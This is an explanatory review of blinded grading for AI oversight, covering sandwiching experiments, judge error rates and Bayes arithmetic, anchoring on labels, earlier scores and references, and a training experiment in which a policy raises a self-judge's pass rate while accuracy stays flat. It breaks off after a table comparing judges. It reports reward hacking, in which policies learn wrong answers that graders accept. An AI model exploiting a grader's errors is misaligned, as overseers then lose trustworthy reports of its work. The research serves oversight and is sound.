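# What an overseer can infer when it is deliberately denied the ground truth

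## What it means to grade without the answer

Developers grade the work of an AI system to decide whether to release the system and how to train it further. Where they can, they compare its answers with an answer key. Blinded grading withholds that key from the grader, who may be a person or another language model. The grader then has to judge whether an answer is right without it, and an overseer has to decide how far to trust the verdict.

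An AI system is asked whether clipping a mute, which is a small weight, onto a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. It answers that the frequency goes down because the mute makes the resonance weaker. A grader with the answer key can quickly mark this correct because it matches the key. A grader without the key needs some knowledge of acoustics to judge it. The grader may know that added mass lowers a resonance frequency, and accept the answer. It may notice that the stated reason concerns the strength of the resonance, not its frequency, and hesitate over a correct conclusion with an irrelevant argument. Or it may accept the answer only because it sounds plausible. An overseer who receives only the word "accept" cannot tell whether the grader knew the acoustics or just found the answer plausible.

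The case is a simplified version of a real one. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) reports it among 237 solutions that three leading models wrote to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard test questions.

### Why withhold a key at all

Some of the tasks that matter most will have no answer key. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) lists summarising very long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values. It adds that if correct labels existed for such tasks, a developer would use them directly instead of relying on a model as judge. But researchers cannot study a grader using only these tasks, because they could not check its grades. They therefore take a task that does have a key, hide the key from the grader, and use it only to measure how well the grader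 did.

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed an influential form of this rehearsal called sandwiching. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a first version of it. The researchers pick a task on which a model is already more capable than ordinary people but less capable than specialists. The ordinary people then try to get reliable answers out of the model. They may question or retrain it, but they may not consult the specialists or anything the specialists have written. The specialists grade the result only at the end of each cycle. If a method passes often enough, the researchers hope people can keep using it where no specialist exists.

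Bowman and colleagues simplified the design. They used fixed labels from two existing test sets instead of specialists, and the participants, four per task in the final results, could only chat with the model. Although the participants lacked the answers and the model was unreliable, they scored higher with its help than either did alone. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from school to professional level, they averaged 57% alone and 75% with the model, whose own best score was 66%. On QuALITY, which asks about stories of some 5,000 words and which they had to answer within five minutes, they went from 49% alone to 77% with the model, which scored 67% by itself.

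The participants were also overconfident. When their pooled vote reached 99% confidence, the highest possible, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. The researchers also showed them the correct answer after each question so that they could learn which tactics worked. An overseer of a system beyond human ability doesn't get this feedback.

Later experiments often replace the people too. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) uses weaker language models instead of the non-experts, which made about five million model calls practical. All these versions still require extrapolation, because a task with a hidden answer key is one that somebody could already solve, and a grader that does well on it may still fail on a task that nobody can solve.

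Another reason to withhold even a good answer key is that a grader who has it may stop examining the reasoning. A grader who checks only conclusions would pass the violin answer, because it matches the key. Yeadon and colleagues had eight language models look for errors in their 237 solutions, with and without the correct final answer. When a solution's final answer was wrong, seeing the correct one raised the share of flawed solutions that the models caught by 0.30. When the final answer was right but the reasoning was flawed, they found no evident gain, although they had only 24 such solutions. When they presented a solution's own wrong conclusion as the correct answer, the models flagged errors less often than with no key. An overseer who wants to know whether a system's reasoning is reliable, and not only whether its final answers are right, should care about flawed solutions that reach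 the right answer, because the same bad argument may lead to a wrong answer next time.

Withholding the answer can make graders too lenient. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared graders that had a reference solution and a marking scheme with graders that had neither. In over 60% of cases, the grader without them gave a higher score, which the paper counts as overestimation. Withholding the answer also doesn't force a grader to read the steps. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes a grader that solved the problem itself, in effect writing its own key, and passed a solution with scrambled steps after seeing that the final answer matched.

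An answer key can also differ from the truth. Of the 99 physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or made no physical sense.

### What a grader may be blind to

Researchers withhold different things, with different effects, and an experiment may combine several of them. A grader may lack:

- The answer key, and nothing else. In the "closed" tasks of Kenton and colleagues in 2024, the judge reads the same question and the same two options as the models that advise it. Its only handicap is that it is often the weaker model.
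- The source material. In the reading tasks of the same study, the judge sees the question and the options but not the article that settles the matter, and depends on the passages that other models choose to quote.
- The candidate answer, meaning the answer it has to grade. A grader can work out its own answer before it takes the candidate into account, or without ever seeing it. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that this commitment sharply reduced the number of wrong answers a judge let through.
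- Other graders' verdicts. If the second member of a panel knows what the first decided, their agreement no longer counts as two opinions.

Withholding the source only leaves the grader with less information, while hiding the candidate answer or the other verdicts guards against anchoring, the pull towards an answer, label or score that a grader saw before forming its own view. "Blind" can also refer to hiding information about authorship rather than correctness. In the blind condition of *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026), the judge isn't told whether a language model or an older kind of program wrote a summary.

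### What a verdict is worth

If a grader can only accept or reject, two rates describe its performance. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The difference, TPR − FPR, is its discrimination, also called Youden's J. A grader that accepts everything has a perfect TPR of 1, but its FPR is also 1, so its discrimination is zero and its verdicts carry no information about which answers are correct.

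Some model graders come close to that. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested language models as judges of programming feedback on 366 incorrect high-school programs. The models recognised over 96% of the valid outputs but rejected under 25% of the invalid ones, so their discrimination was below 0.25.

How much an overseer should believe an "accept" depends on how often the system is right to begin with, which the grader does not supply. If a grader with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 sees 100 answers, 50 of them right, it accepts 45 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right with probability 45/60, or 0.75. If the questions are harder and only 10 of the 100 answers are right, the same grader accepts 9 right answers and 27 wrong ones, and the probability drops to 9/36, or 0.25. This follows from Bayes' theorem, and it matters especially for blinded grading because the tasks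 for which nobody has a key may well be those on which systems are often wrong.

Overseers usually look at many verdicts together, as a pass rate, the share of all answers that the grader accepts:

pass rate = accuracy × TPR + (1 − accuracy) × FPR

With an accuracy of 0.5 and the grader above, this comes to 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. An accuracy of 0.25 and an FPR of 0.5 also give 0.225 + 0.375 = 0.60.

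| Accuracy | TPR | FPR | Pass rate | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.375 |

An overseer cannot infer a system's accuracy from its pass rate alone. A 60% pass rate could come from a system that is right half the time, or from one that is right a quarter of the time but graded more leniently.

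With the two error rates in hand, one can solve the formula for accuracy:

accuracy = (pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which dates from 1978 and comes from work on imperfect screening tests. In their worked case, which has the same rates of 0.9 and 0.3, the raw pass rate overstates accuracy when the true accuracy is below 0.75 and understates it when the true accuracy is above 0.75. The correction requires the TPR and FPR, and estimating them takes a sample of answers with known labels. In one of their examples, it takes about 200 such answers to get an interval for accuracy narrower than 0.1. An overseer with no labels cannot make this correction. Rates from a similar task with an answer key might serve if the grader behaves the same way on both tasks, but the overseer cannot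 check that.

The correction divides by discrimination, so low discrimination magnifies any error in the measured pass rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this makes the estimate unstable. An error of 0.03 in the pass rate shifts the estimated accuracy by 0.05 if discrimination is 0.6, and by 0.3 if it is 0.1.

### Why training finds the grader's errors

All this arithmetic treats the answers as given. Once the grades feed back into training, the answers change in response to them.

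In reinforcement learning, a model called the policy writes answers to a question, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The cycle repeats with further questions. In the classic recipe, which Lambert (2025) explains at length in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the scores come from a reward model, a second network that has learned from human comparisons which of two texts people prefer. Other methods, of which direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best known, skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs. Each pair contains two answers to the same question, with the better one marked, and training makes that answer more probable relative to the other. The pairs need not come from people. Zhou, for example, pairs an answer that a judge accepted with one it rejected.

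Correctness affects training only through the grade. When the grader accepts a wrong answer, the update makes similar answers more probable, just as it would for a right one. A policy that tries many things will eventually produce some type of wrong answer that the grader tends to accept, and if that type is easier to produce than a correct answer, training moves towards it. This can happen without any intention to deceive. The result is reward hacking, in which the grade rises because the policy exploits the grader's errors, while the work gets no better. Lambert treats it as an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

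The damage depends on the kind of error. Suppose the grader errs at random. Common training algorithms compare several answers to the same question, so learning depends on how much higher correct answers score on average than wrong ones. The grader gives a mark of 1 to correct answers at the rate TPR and to wrong ones at the rate FPR, so this difference is TPR − FPR, the grader's discrimination. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that the policy learns if the difference is positive, drifts if it is zero, and learns the wrong thing if it is negative.

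Errors with a pattern are more dangerous than random ones, because a policy can learn the pattern. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, whereas false acceptances that a policy can learn to trigger may stall or ruin training, sometimes from a low initial error rate. In one experiment in their survey, a checker for arithmetic tasks was altered so that the word "python" triggered false acceptances. The policy ended with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this harm, because the policy had too little to gain from it.

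A grader's FPR therefore depends partly on which wrong answers it is given, and training changes those. Suppose the pass rate climbs from 0.60 to 0.72 during a training run, with the TPR steady at 0.9. Accuracy may have risen from 0.5 to 0.7 with the FPR still at 0.3, or it may have stayed at 0.5 while the FPR rose from 0.3 to 0.54. Without a key, the overseer cannot tell which happened and does not know whether to continue or stop. To find out, researchers keep a set of audit labels, which are ground truth withheld from both the grader and the policy. Zhou used such labels and found that the pass rate rose while accuracy did not change.

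Researchers have tried several ways to improve a blinded grader's verdicts. They can show the grader a reference answer, a label or the source text, any of which may anchor the grader as well as inform it. They can have it commit to its own answer before it considers the candidate. With several graders, they can count votes or use peer prediction, which rewards each answer for how well it helps to predict the others. Consistency checks use the model's own answers to related questions, which cannot all be right if they contradict one another. A rubric lists what the grader should look for. Debate adds an opponent with an incentive to point out flaws, either to help a judge with a single decision or to produce the grades for a whole training run. For each method, an overseer needs to know whether it widens the gap between TPR and FPR, and whether that gap survives once a policy trains against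 it. If the gap does not survive, the overseer also needs to know how many of the grader's errors the trained model learns.

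## What graders do when they are shown an answer, a label or the source

Long before anyone used language models as judges, psychologists and forensic scientists worried that knowing an outcome, or somebody else's result, distorts people's judgement.

In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. They gave students accounts of risky decisions, such as a surgeon's choice to attempt a dangerous heart operation, together with the odds the surgeon knew. Students who read that the patient recovered thought better of the decision than students who read that the patient died, although the surgeon had known the same things in both versions. A grader who sees that a final answer matches the key may likewise think better of the reasoning behind it.

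A related error can occur in forensic work, where seeing a suspect's DNA profile may influence how an analyst interprets a faint or mixed sample from the crime scene. Forensic laboratories have a procedure to guard against this, called sequential unmasking, which Dan Krane and colleagues proposed in 2008. The analyst interprets the sample and records the result before seeing the profile. The analyst then sees the profile to make the comparison, but any later change to the interpretation can be detected from the record.

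Language models need not share these weaknesses, and what the experiments found depends a good deal on what the judge saw.

### Labels

Tapwal and colleagues tested whether labels alone can change a verdict. They had a language model write two paraphrased summaries of each document, then asked five small open models to pick the better summary or call a tie. In the "true" condition, summary 1 was labelled as the work of a language model and summary 2 as the work of an older program that copies out sentences, although one model had written both summaries in these pairs. The researchers also swapped the labels and tried placebo badges that looked credible but meant nothing. The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each judge chose summary 1 when it gave its verdict directly.

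| Judge | No labels | "True" labels | Flipped labels | Placebo badges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Without labels the judges split their choices almost evenly, and with labels most of them chose summary 1 nearly every time. Flipping the labels didn't move them to summary 2, as it should have if they had been following the labels. The paper's main text reports negligible anchoring under flipped labels, but its appendix reports strong anchoring. The counts support only the claim that adding labels changed the verdicts a great deal, but not reliably in the direction the labels indicated. That is still bad for an overseer, because the verdict now depends on something other than the texts. The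 study gives no confidence intervals, and its judges have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to stronger models.

Asking the judges to work through four criteria before the verdict did not stop the labels from influencing them. Under that prompt, Gemma called a tie on 840 of the 1,000 pairs without labels, but on only 215 with the "true" labels. A stricter procedure worked much better. The judge first writes notes on each criterion, with quotations but no verdict, and then scores from those notes alone, without editing them. Gemma then called 937 ties without labels and between 923 and 928 with them.

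Ties were mostly the right verdict. Two people compared 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92. With so few real differences, the experiment cannot show whether the procedure helps a judge find one or only makes it more likely to call a tie.

### Earlier scores

In many automated workflows, a model revises its work until a judge passes it, and the judge's prompt may still contain the score from the previous round. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) measures how that earlier score affects the judge. It cites a classic experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, in which people estimated the share of African countries in the United Nations at 25% if a wheel of fortune had just stopped at 10, and at 45% if it had stopped at 65.

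Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the marking scheme. In another, it also described the text as a revision and gave the attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew that score at random from below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the text, though the prompt presented it as genuine. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when they saw it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while the averages of the two larger Llama models barely changed. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude as the judge and by 14 with GPT-4.1.

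It is less clear whether the earlier score itself affects the new one, because the prompt also added the revision notice and the attempt count, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. With these additions, GPT-4.1's score for one piece of creative writing fell from 5.0 to about 4.4, and the drop was almost the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. But on a summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27.

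A low score from a competent earlier grader is evidence, so a later grader who sees it can reasonably mark down in response. But the overseer can then no longer count the two scores as independent.

The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 on messages from a compliance system, which humans had labelled as breaking the rules or not. An older classifier had misjudged 222 of these messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the errors when it judged the messages without seeing the classifier's label, but only 11.3% when it saw the wrong label. The researchers then attached wrong labels to another 219 messages that the classifier had judged correctly, and GPT-4.1's accuracy on them fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

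They tried two remedies, an instruction to analyse the work step by step and a warning to disregard earlier scores. Neither helped when GPT-4.1 scored a summary. The earlier score and its surrounding details lowered the mark by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with step-by-step analysis. The warning used 6% more tokens (the units of text developers pay for) and the analysis 18% more. The warning did work on the compliance messages, where accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong label. Step-by-step analysis still left a loss of 5.5 points there. An overseer would have to test a remedy on each task, since it may work on one and fail on another, whereas leaving the earlier score out of the prompt costs nothing.

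Showing graders a score for a different piece of work does not seem to do this damage. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) gave judges a scored example from another question to illustrate the scoring scale. Accuracy at picking the best of four answers rose by one or two percentage points from a baseline of 71.7%, but the gain vanished when the researchers averaged eight scores per answer.

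### A reference that is wrong

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found that many judges overrule a wrong reference answer rather than accept wrong answers that match it.

In one experiment, researchers took questions from four factual question sets and replaced the correct reference answer with a wrong one. The replacement was either plausible or a random answer of the same type, so that Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* became Bing Russell instead of Shere Khan. The judge then graded two answers, one that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the replacement. It was told to grade against the reference it had, so it should have accepted "Bing Russell".

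On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, GPT-4o accepted only 26.8% of the answers that matched a random replacement for the reference answer. With plausible replacements it accepted 71.2%. In the Mowgli case, a judge reasoned that the reference was wrong, that the candidate repeated the error, and that the right answer was Shere Khan. The judge was correct about the book, so this is a failure only if its job is to apply the reference.

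When the replacement reference was the answer that the judge itself would have given, the judge graded about as well as with the original, so the judges had not simply misunderstood the task. They overruled the reference more often on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly. This fits the explanation that they fall back on what they learned in training, especially where they learned it well.

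On NQ-Open, the gap between GPT-4o's accuracy with original references and with random ones was 37 points. Telling it to rely solely on the reference narrowed the gap to 23 points, while step-by-step reasoning widened it to 40. Using a larger model did not reliably narrow it. But GPT-5, the strongest of the 13 judges, accepted 98.7% of the answers that matched a random replacement, so the gap is not a fixed property of language-model judges. One small reasoning model, Qwen-3-4B-think, mostly accepted answers that matched a wrong reference, but on science questions it also accepted about three quarters of the true answers that contradicted a wrong reference.

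These results seem to clash with those of Yeadon and colleagues, whose models flagged fewer errors when they saw a solution's own wrong conclusion presented as the correct answer. Question difficulty may explain the difference, because their physics problems were hard enough that a judge often has no firm answer of its own, whereas most language models can name Mowgli's enemy. If that is right, a judge rejects a wrong reference answer on questions it could grade without one, and follows it on the hard questions, where an overseer most needs the help. None of these experiments varied difficulty alone, so this explanation is a conjecture.

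Because of these two behaviours, an overseer cannot tell from a verdict of "correct" alone whether the answer agrees with the key or with the judge.

### A reference with gaps

Even a true reference can mislead a grader if it leaves out other correct answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared automatic grading with human labels on short factual questions. Exact matching against the reference list rejected 48 of 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Some rejected answers were paraphrases, and in other cases the list was incomplete or partly wrong. Accepting any answer that contained a listed one cut the wrongful rejections to 19 but let two wrong answers through.

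A language model can recognise a paraphrase of a listed reference answer, but it has no reference for correct answers missing from the list. One judge that saw only the references was too strict on 66 of 624 answers and too lenient on five. An overseer would therefore underestimate a system that gives correct but unlisted answers. Training on those grades would push the system towards the listed answers.

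Feng and colleagues then built a grader that accepts any answer that matches the reference and otherwise consults facts retrieved from Wikipedia. It searches with only the question, so the candidate answer cannot influence which evidence it finds. The table compares this grader with the best reference-only judge on fresh answers.

| Grader | Average score given to wrong answers | Average shortfall on correct answers |
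|---|---|---|
| References only | 0.027 | 0.198 |
| References and retrieved facts | 0.073 | 0.082 |

Scores run from 0 to 1, so for a grader that only accepts or rejects, the middle column is its false-positive rate and the last column is one minus its true-positive rate. On that reading, discrimination rises from about 0.78 to 0.85. The new grader is more lenient towards wrong answers but much less likely to reject correct ones. It also fills in a structured form and falls back on the model's own knowledge when the facts don't cover the question, so retrieval may not account for all of the improvement.

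Gaps in other supporting material have a similar effect. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) gave four judges a record to consult while they checked whether documents were up to date. When the record had gaps, the judges missed faults that they could find from the texts alone. With a warning that the record was incomplete, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of these faults again, but their false alarms also returned to the level they had without any record. These judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, instead of weighing the two case by case. The test had only 24 pairs of texts with such gaps.

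### Judges without the source

The evidence so far favours showing a judge less, but *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, October 2026) shows the harm in withholding too much. The study used seven public datasets and gave the same judge the same text with and without the material the text had to be faithful to, such as a source article or a set of instructions.

The authors, who work at a company called Hosho, wrote down numerical predictions before each round of experiments, with 83 clauses in all. They tested 81 of the clauses, and only 32 met their threshold, though 50 went in the predicted direction. They keep the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders cannot confirm when they were written. The missed predictions count against the authors' general theory of what a judge needs, which they drew from cybernetics, more than against the direct comparisons,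 many of which rely on published labels or on a program that checks the result.

In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not settle the question. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. But one of the passages gave a price range per square foot, and the judge flagged the reply once it could read the passages.

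Greater skill helps little when a judge sees only the reply. Suppose the same reply is right if the source passages don't mention cost and wrong if they state it. The judge has the same input in both cases, so it must accept the reply with the same probability. Its true-positive rate then equals its false-positive rate, and it can't distinguish the two cases, however capable it is. General knowledge can help only by suggesting which case is more likely.

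Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents. Their results were reported as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed claims a judge catches and the share of sound claims it leaves alone. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives discrimination. The three judges' discrimination was 0.13 to 0.17 without the document and 0.55 to 0.59 with it. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini Flash, yet it did far worse without the document than Flash did with it. Three judges are too few to establish an upper limit on discrimination without the document, and a model that happened to know the facts in the documents could do better.

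The judges without the source were often too harsh. On news summaries, Gemini without the article caught 93% of the false sentences but also flagged 80% of the true ones. With the article, it flagged 31% of the true sentences and caught slightly fewer of the false ones.

Access to the source barely helped on long documents, and on translations out of English the judge found fewer errors when it had the original text. The judge also doesn't need much of the source, provided it has the right part. On one set of questions, when given only the three sentences nearest each claim, or 11% of the source, the judge found 98% of the errors it could find with the full source but raised slightly more false alarms. Giving it a source from a different question raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

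### Why a reference helps on some tasks

Kumar and colleagues also tried giving graders a reference answer, either with the source or instead of it. The effect depended on how many acceptable answers a task has. The table shows their results for Gemini, converted into discrimination.

| What the judge saw besides the answer | News summaries | Single-answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| No source or reference | 0.13 | 0.29 |
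| Reference only | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| Source only | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Source and reference | 0.24 | 0.81 |

Good summaries of the same news article can select different facts, so a judge that compares a summary with one reference may flag true sentences as unsupported because the reference lacks them. This seems to happen even when the judge also has the article, which supports those sentences. False alarms rose from 31% with the article alone to 70% with the article and a reference. The researchers suggest that the judge compares the summary with the reference because both are short, which makes this easier than searching the article for the relevant passage, but they did not test this explanation. The result held in three runs, all with the same dataset and judge. It also depends on a second language model to decide whether a complaint refers to a particular sentence, and no person checked those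 decisions.

On questions with one correct answer, a mismatch with the reference usually means an error. Part of the large gain arises because correct answers repeat the reference, which makes them easy for the judge to accept. But the judge also caught slightly more wrong answers with the reference than with the source (88% versus 85%). The researchers ran this comparison after their planned tests and call it exploratory.

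On the same questions, a judge with neither source nor reference wrongly flagged 54% of the correct answers when it saw the question and answer together, compared with 20% when it saw the answer alone. The two prompts also differed in wording. The researchers think the question prompted the judge to produce its own answer and use that as a reference. That would resemble what Lee, Hwang and colleagues saw when judges overruled an answer key.

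### Revising on a blind judge's complaints

A bad verdict does more damage when a system acts on it. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge's complaints to the model that had written the text and let it revise. They used IFEval, a test in which a program can check whether a response meets constraints such as length or format. The judge saw the response but not the request or the constraints. After one round of revision, the share of constraints met by the responses fell from 84% to 70%.

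When the model was told only to revise, without any complaints, the share rose to 87%, so revision alone did not cause the fall. The model fixed about as many constraints either way, 90 with the blind judge's complaints and 98 without, but it broke 331 with the complaints and 56 without. In 185 of the 331 cases, the judge had complained about a constraint that the response already met. The rest were side effects of other edits. On a smaller sample, the share kept falling with each round, from 85% to 73%, 71% and 68%.

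| After one round of revision | IFEval constraints met | Factual answers correct | Arithmetic solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Complaints from a blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Instruction to revise, no complaints | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Complaints from an informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| A program's list of the actual failures | 90% | 81% | 91% |

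The fall to 70% occurred when the whole task was hidden from the judge, which few developers would do. In a milder, more realistic version, the judge saw the user's request but not the constraints, as can happen when a developer keeps them in a separate set of instructions. Revising with its complaints lowered the share of constraints met by 8 points on a sample of 300 responses, while revising without complaints raised it by 6. On the factual questions, the blind judge saw the question but not the supporting passage, and its complaints did about as much damage as an instruction to revise without any complaints.

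Seeing the task does not guarantee useful feedback. Gemini's complaints on IFEval were barely better than none, and on arithmetic the solutions got slightly worse even though Gemini could read the problem. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini, the informed judge improved the results on all three tests, but the blind judge still lowered them. Gemini's weakness was its false complaints, so an overseer who lets a system revise automatically should care about how many of a judge's complaints are true as well as how many errors it finds.

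### What to hide and what to show

Whether to hide information from an overseer depends on whether it affects the correct verdict. A summary's quality doesn't depend on which program wrote it or, at least when the overseer wants a second opinion, on the score it received earlier. Developers can therefore leave both out, which is safer than showing them with a warning. The overseer does need the source article and the instructions, because a correct response can be wrong if either changes. Without them, the overseer has to guess or, as in debates with a hidden passage, rely on what others quote.

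Whether to show a judge a reference answer depends on the task and on what the judge grades. If a question has one correct answer and the judge grades only the conclusion, a reference is worth showing as long as the overseer has reason to trust it. For a summary or another open-ended task, a single reference is better left out, and the judge can be given retrieved facts or the source instead. When the judge has to grade the reasoning behind a correct conclusion, the findings of Yeadon and colleagues give little reason to expect a reference to help.

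An overseer with an imperfect key could also follow the order that forensic laboratories use, having the judge record a verdict without the reference, then see it and grade again. If the verdicts differ, either the judge or the key is wrong, and a person could review those cases first. No experiment in this section tested this with references, though some graders already commit first in this way to avoid anchoring on the candidate answer.

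Hiding the answer key is no reason to hide everything else. Even if nobody has the correct summary of a 300-page contract, the overseer has the contract and can give the judge the pages that bear on each claim.

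## A grader that scores a shown answer without a key

An arithmetic word problem contains everything needed to solve it, so a judge that reads the problem and a candidate answer could work out the solution and check the answer without a key or source text. Developers who use such verdicts to reward a model assume that the verdicts roughly track correctness. In July 2026, Zhou tested that assumption by training a policy against this kind of judge. The judge accepted most wrong answers from the start and about nine in ten after training.

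### The training loop and the audit

The main experiment used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The same model wrote the answers and judged them, an arrangement known as self-play. Each round went as follows:

1. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions.
2. Acting as the judge, it read each question with one answer and its working, and gave a score from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.5 counted as an acceptance.
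3. If the judge had accepted one answer to a question and rejected another, the two became a preference pair.
4. DPO updated the model on these pairs.

After two rounds, Zhou tested the model on 1,319 separate test questions. A program compared the model's final answers with hidden audit labels, which is easy because the correct answers are whole numbers. Zhou ran the procedure with three random seeds, so the random choices in sampling and training differed each time.

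Zhou deliberately suppressed the policy's reasoning by turning off its thinking mode and requiring a fixed answer format, which kept its accuracy near 20%. The same model gets 93% right when it acts as a judge and solves the problems itself. The restrictions gave Zhou plenty of wrong answers to study on an easy task, but few developers would train a model this way.

During training, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. An overseer who saw only the pass rate would think a decent model had become an excellent one. Training widened the gap between pass rate and accuracy from 0.51 to 0.74, so more than two thirds of the final gap existed before training.

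Because one model played both roles, the judge might have grown more lenient. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes an "always-yes collapse", in which a model that grades itself learns to approve almost everything. In that experiment, the model's score on IFEval fell by about 19 points over 400 training steps. Zhou checked whether the judge had grown more lenient by having the original, untrained judge grade the wrong answers to 128 of the test questions. It accepted 65% of those written before training and 89% of those written afterwards. The judge was the same both times, so the increase must have come from a change in the answers. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter on average and cleanly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

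In a control run, Zhou rewarded answers for matching the correct one instead of for getting the judge's approval. The gap then barely changed and accuracy rose by 0.03, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's verdicts, not from DPO itself. The small gain in accuracy also shows that this policy, with its reasoning suppressed, had little room to increase its reward by answering correctly more often.

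### What an acceptance was worth

Before training, the judge accepted 96.4% of right answers and 65.1% of wrong ones. Putting these rates and the accuracy of 0.209 into the pass-rate formula reproduces the starting figure:

0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716

The table gives the same calculation per 1,000 answers, before and after training.

| Per 1,000 answers | Before training | After training |
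|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 201 | 195 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 515 | 723 |
| Right answers rejected | 8 | 7 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 276 | 75 |
| Chance that any answer is right | 21% | 20% |
| Chance that an accepted answer is right | 28% | 21% |

The second column adds up to a pass rate of 0.918, below the reported 0.938, because Zhou gives the judge's error rates for the seed with the mildest effect but averages the pass rate over all three seeds.

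The judge's acceptance of an answer raised the chance that it was right by seven percentage points before training and by one point afterwards. Rejections lost less of their value as evidence. About 3% of rejected answers were right before training and about 9% afterwards, so an overseer could still have treated a rejection as a sign of error. But the judge rejected 284 answers in 1,000 before training and only 82 afterwards.

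### How large the gap can get

Subtracting accuracy from both sides of the pass-rate formula gives the gap:

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × FPR − accuracy × (1 − TPR)

Wrong answers that the judge accepts widen the gap, and right answers that it rejects narrow it. The gap reaches its maximum of 1 − accuracy when the judge accepts every answer, so that FPR and TPR are both 1.

Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but no experiment could violate it, because it only restates that a pass rate cannot be higher than 1. The experiments can show how close training brings the gap to its ceiling.

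| Policy and task | Starting accuracy | Ceiling | Gap after training | FPR after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, maths, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 0.906 |
| 8B model, maths, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 0.930 |
| 4B model, maths, reasoning allowed | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 0.540 |
| 4B model, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | not reported |

TruthfulQA is a set of factual questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. On these questions, the judge was slightly too strict and there was no inflation. In the third row, which is based on a single seed, the judge still accepted over half of the wrong answers, but the policy produced few of them.

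If accuracy in that third row stayed near its starting value of 84%, the pass rate was about 0.92, almost the same as the 0.94 in the first row, where accuracy was 20%. An overseer can therefore use the ceiling as a warning only if they have an estimate of accuracy from another source.

### Why larger judges, other families and a panel failed

Zhou had other models grade the same answers but did not train against those models. The table gives their error rates for the seed with the mildest effect.

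| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training | Discrimination, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (same model as the policy) | 65% → 91% | 0.31 → 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 83% | 0.36 → 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 0.38 → 0.17 |
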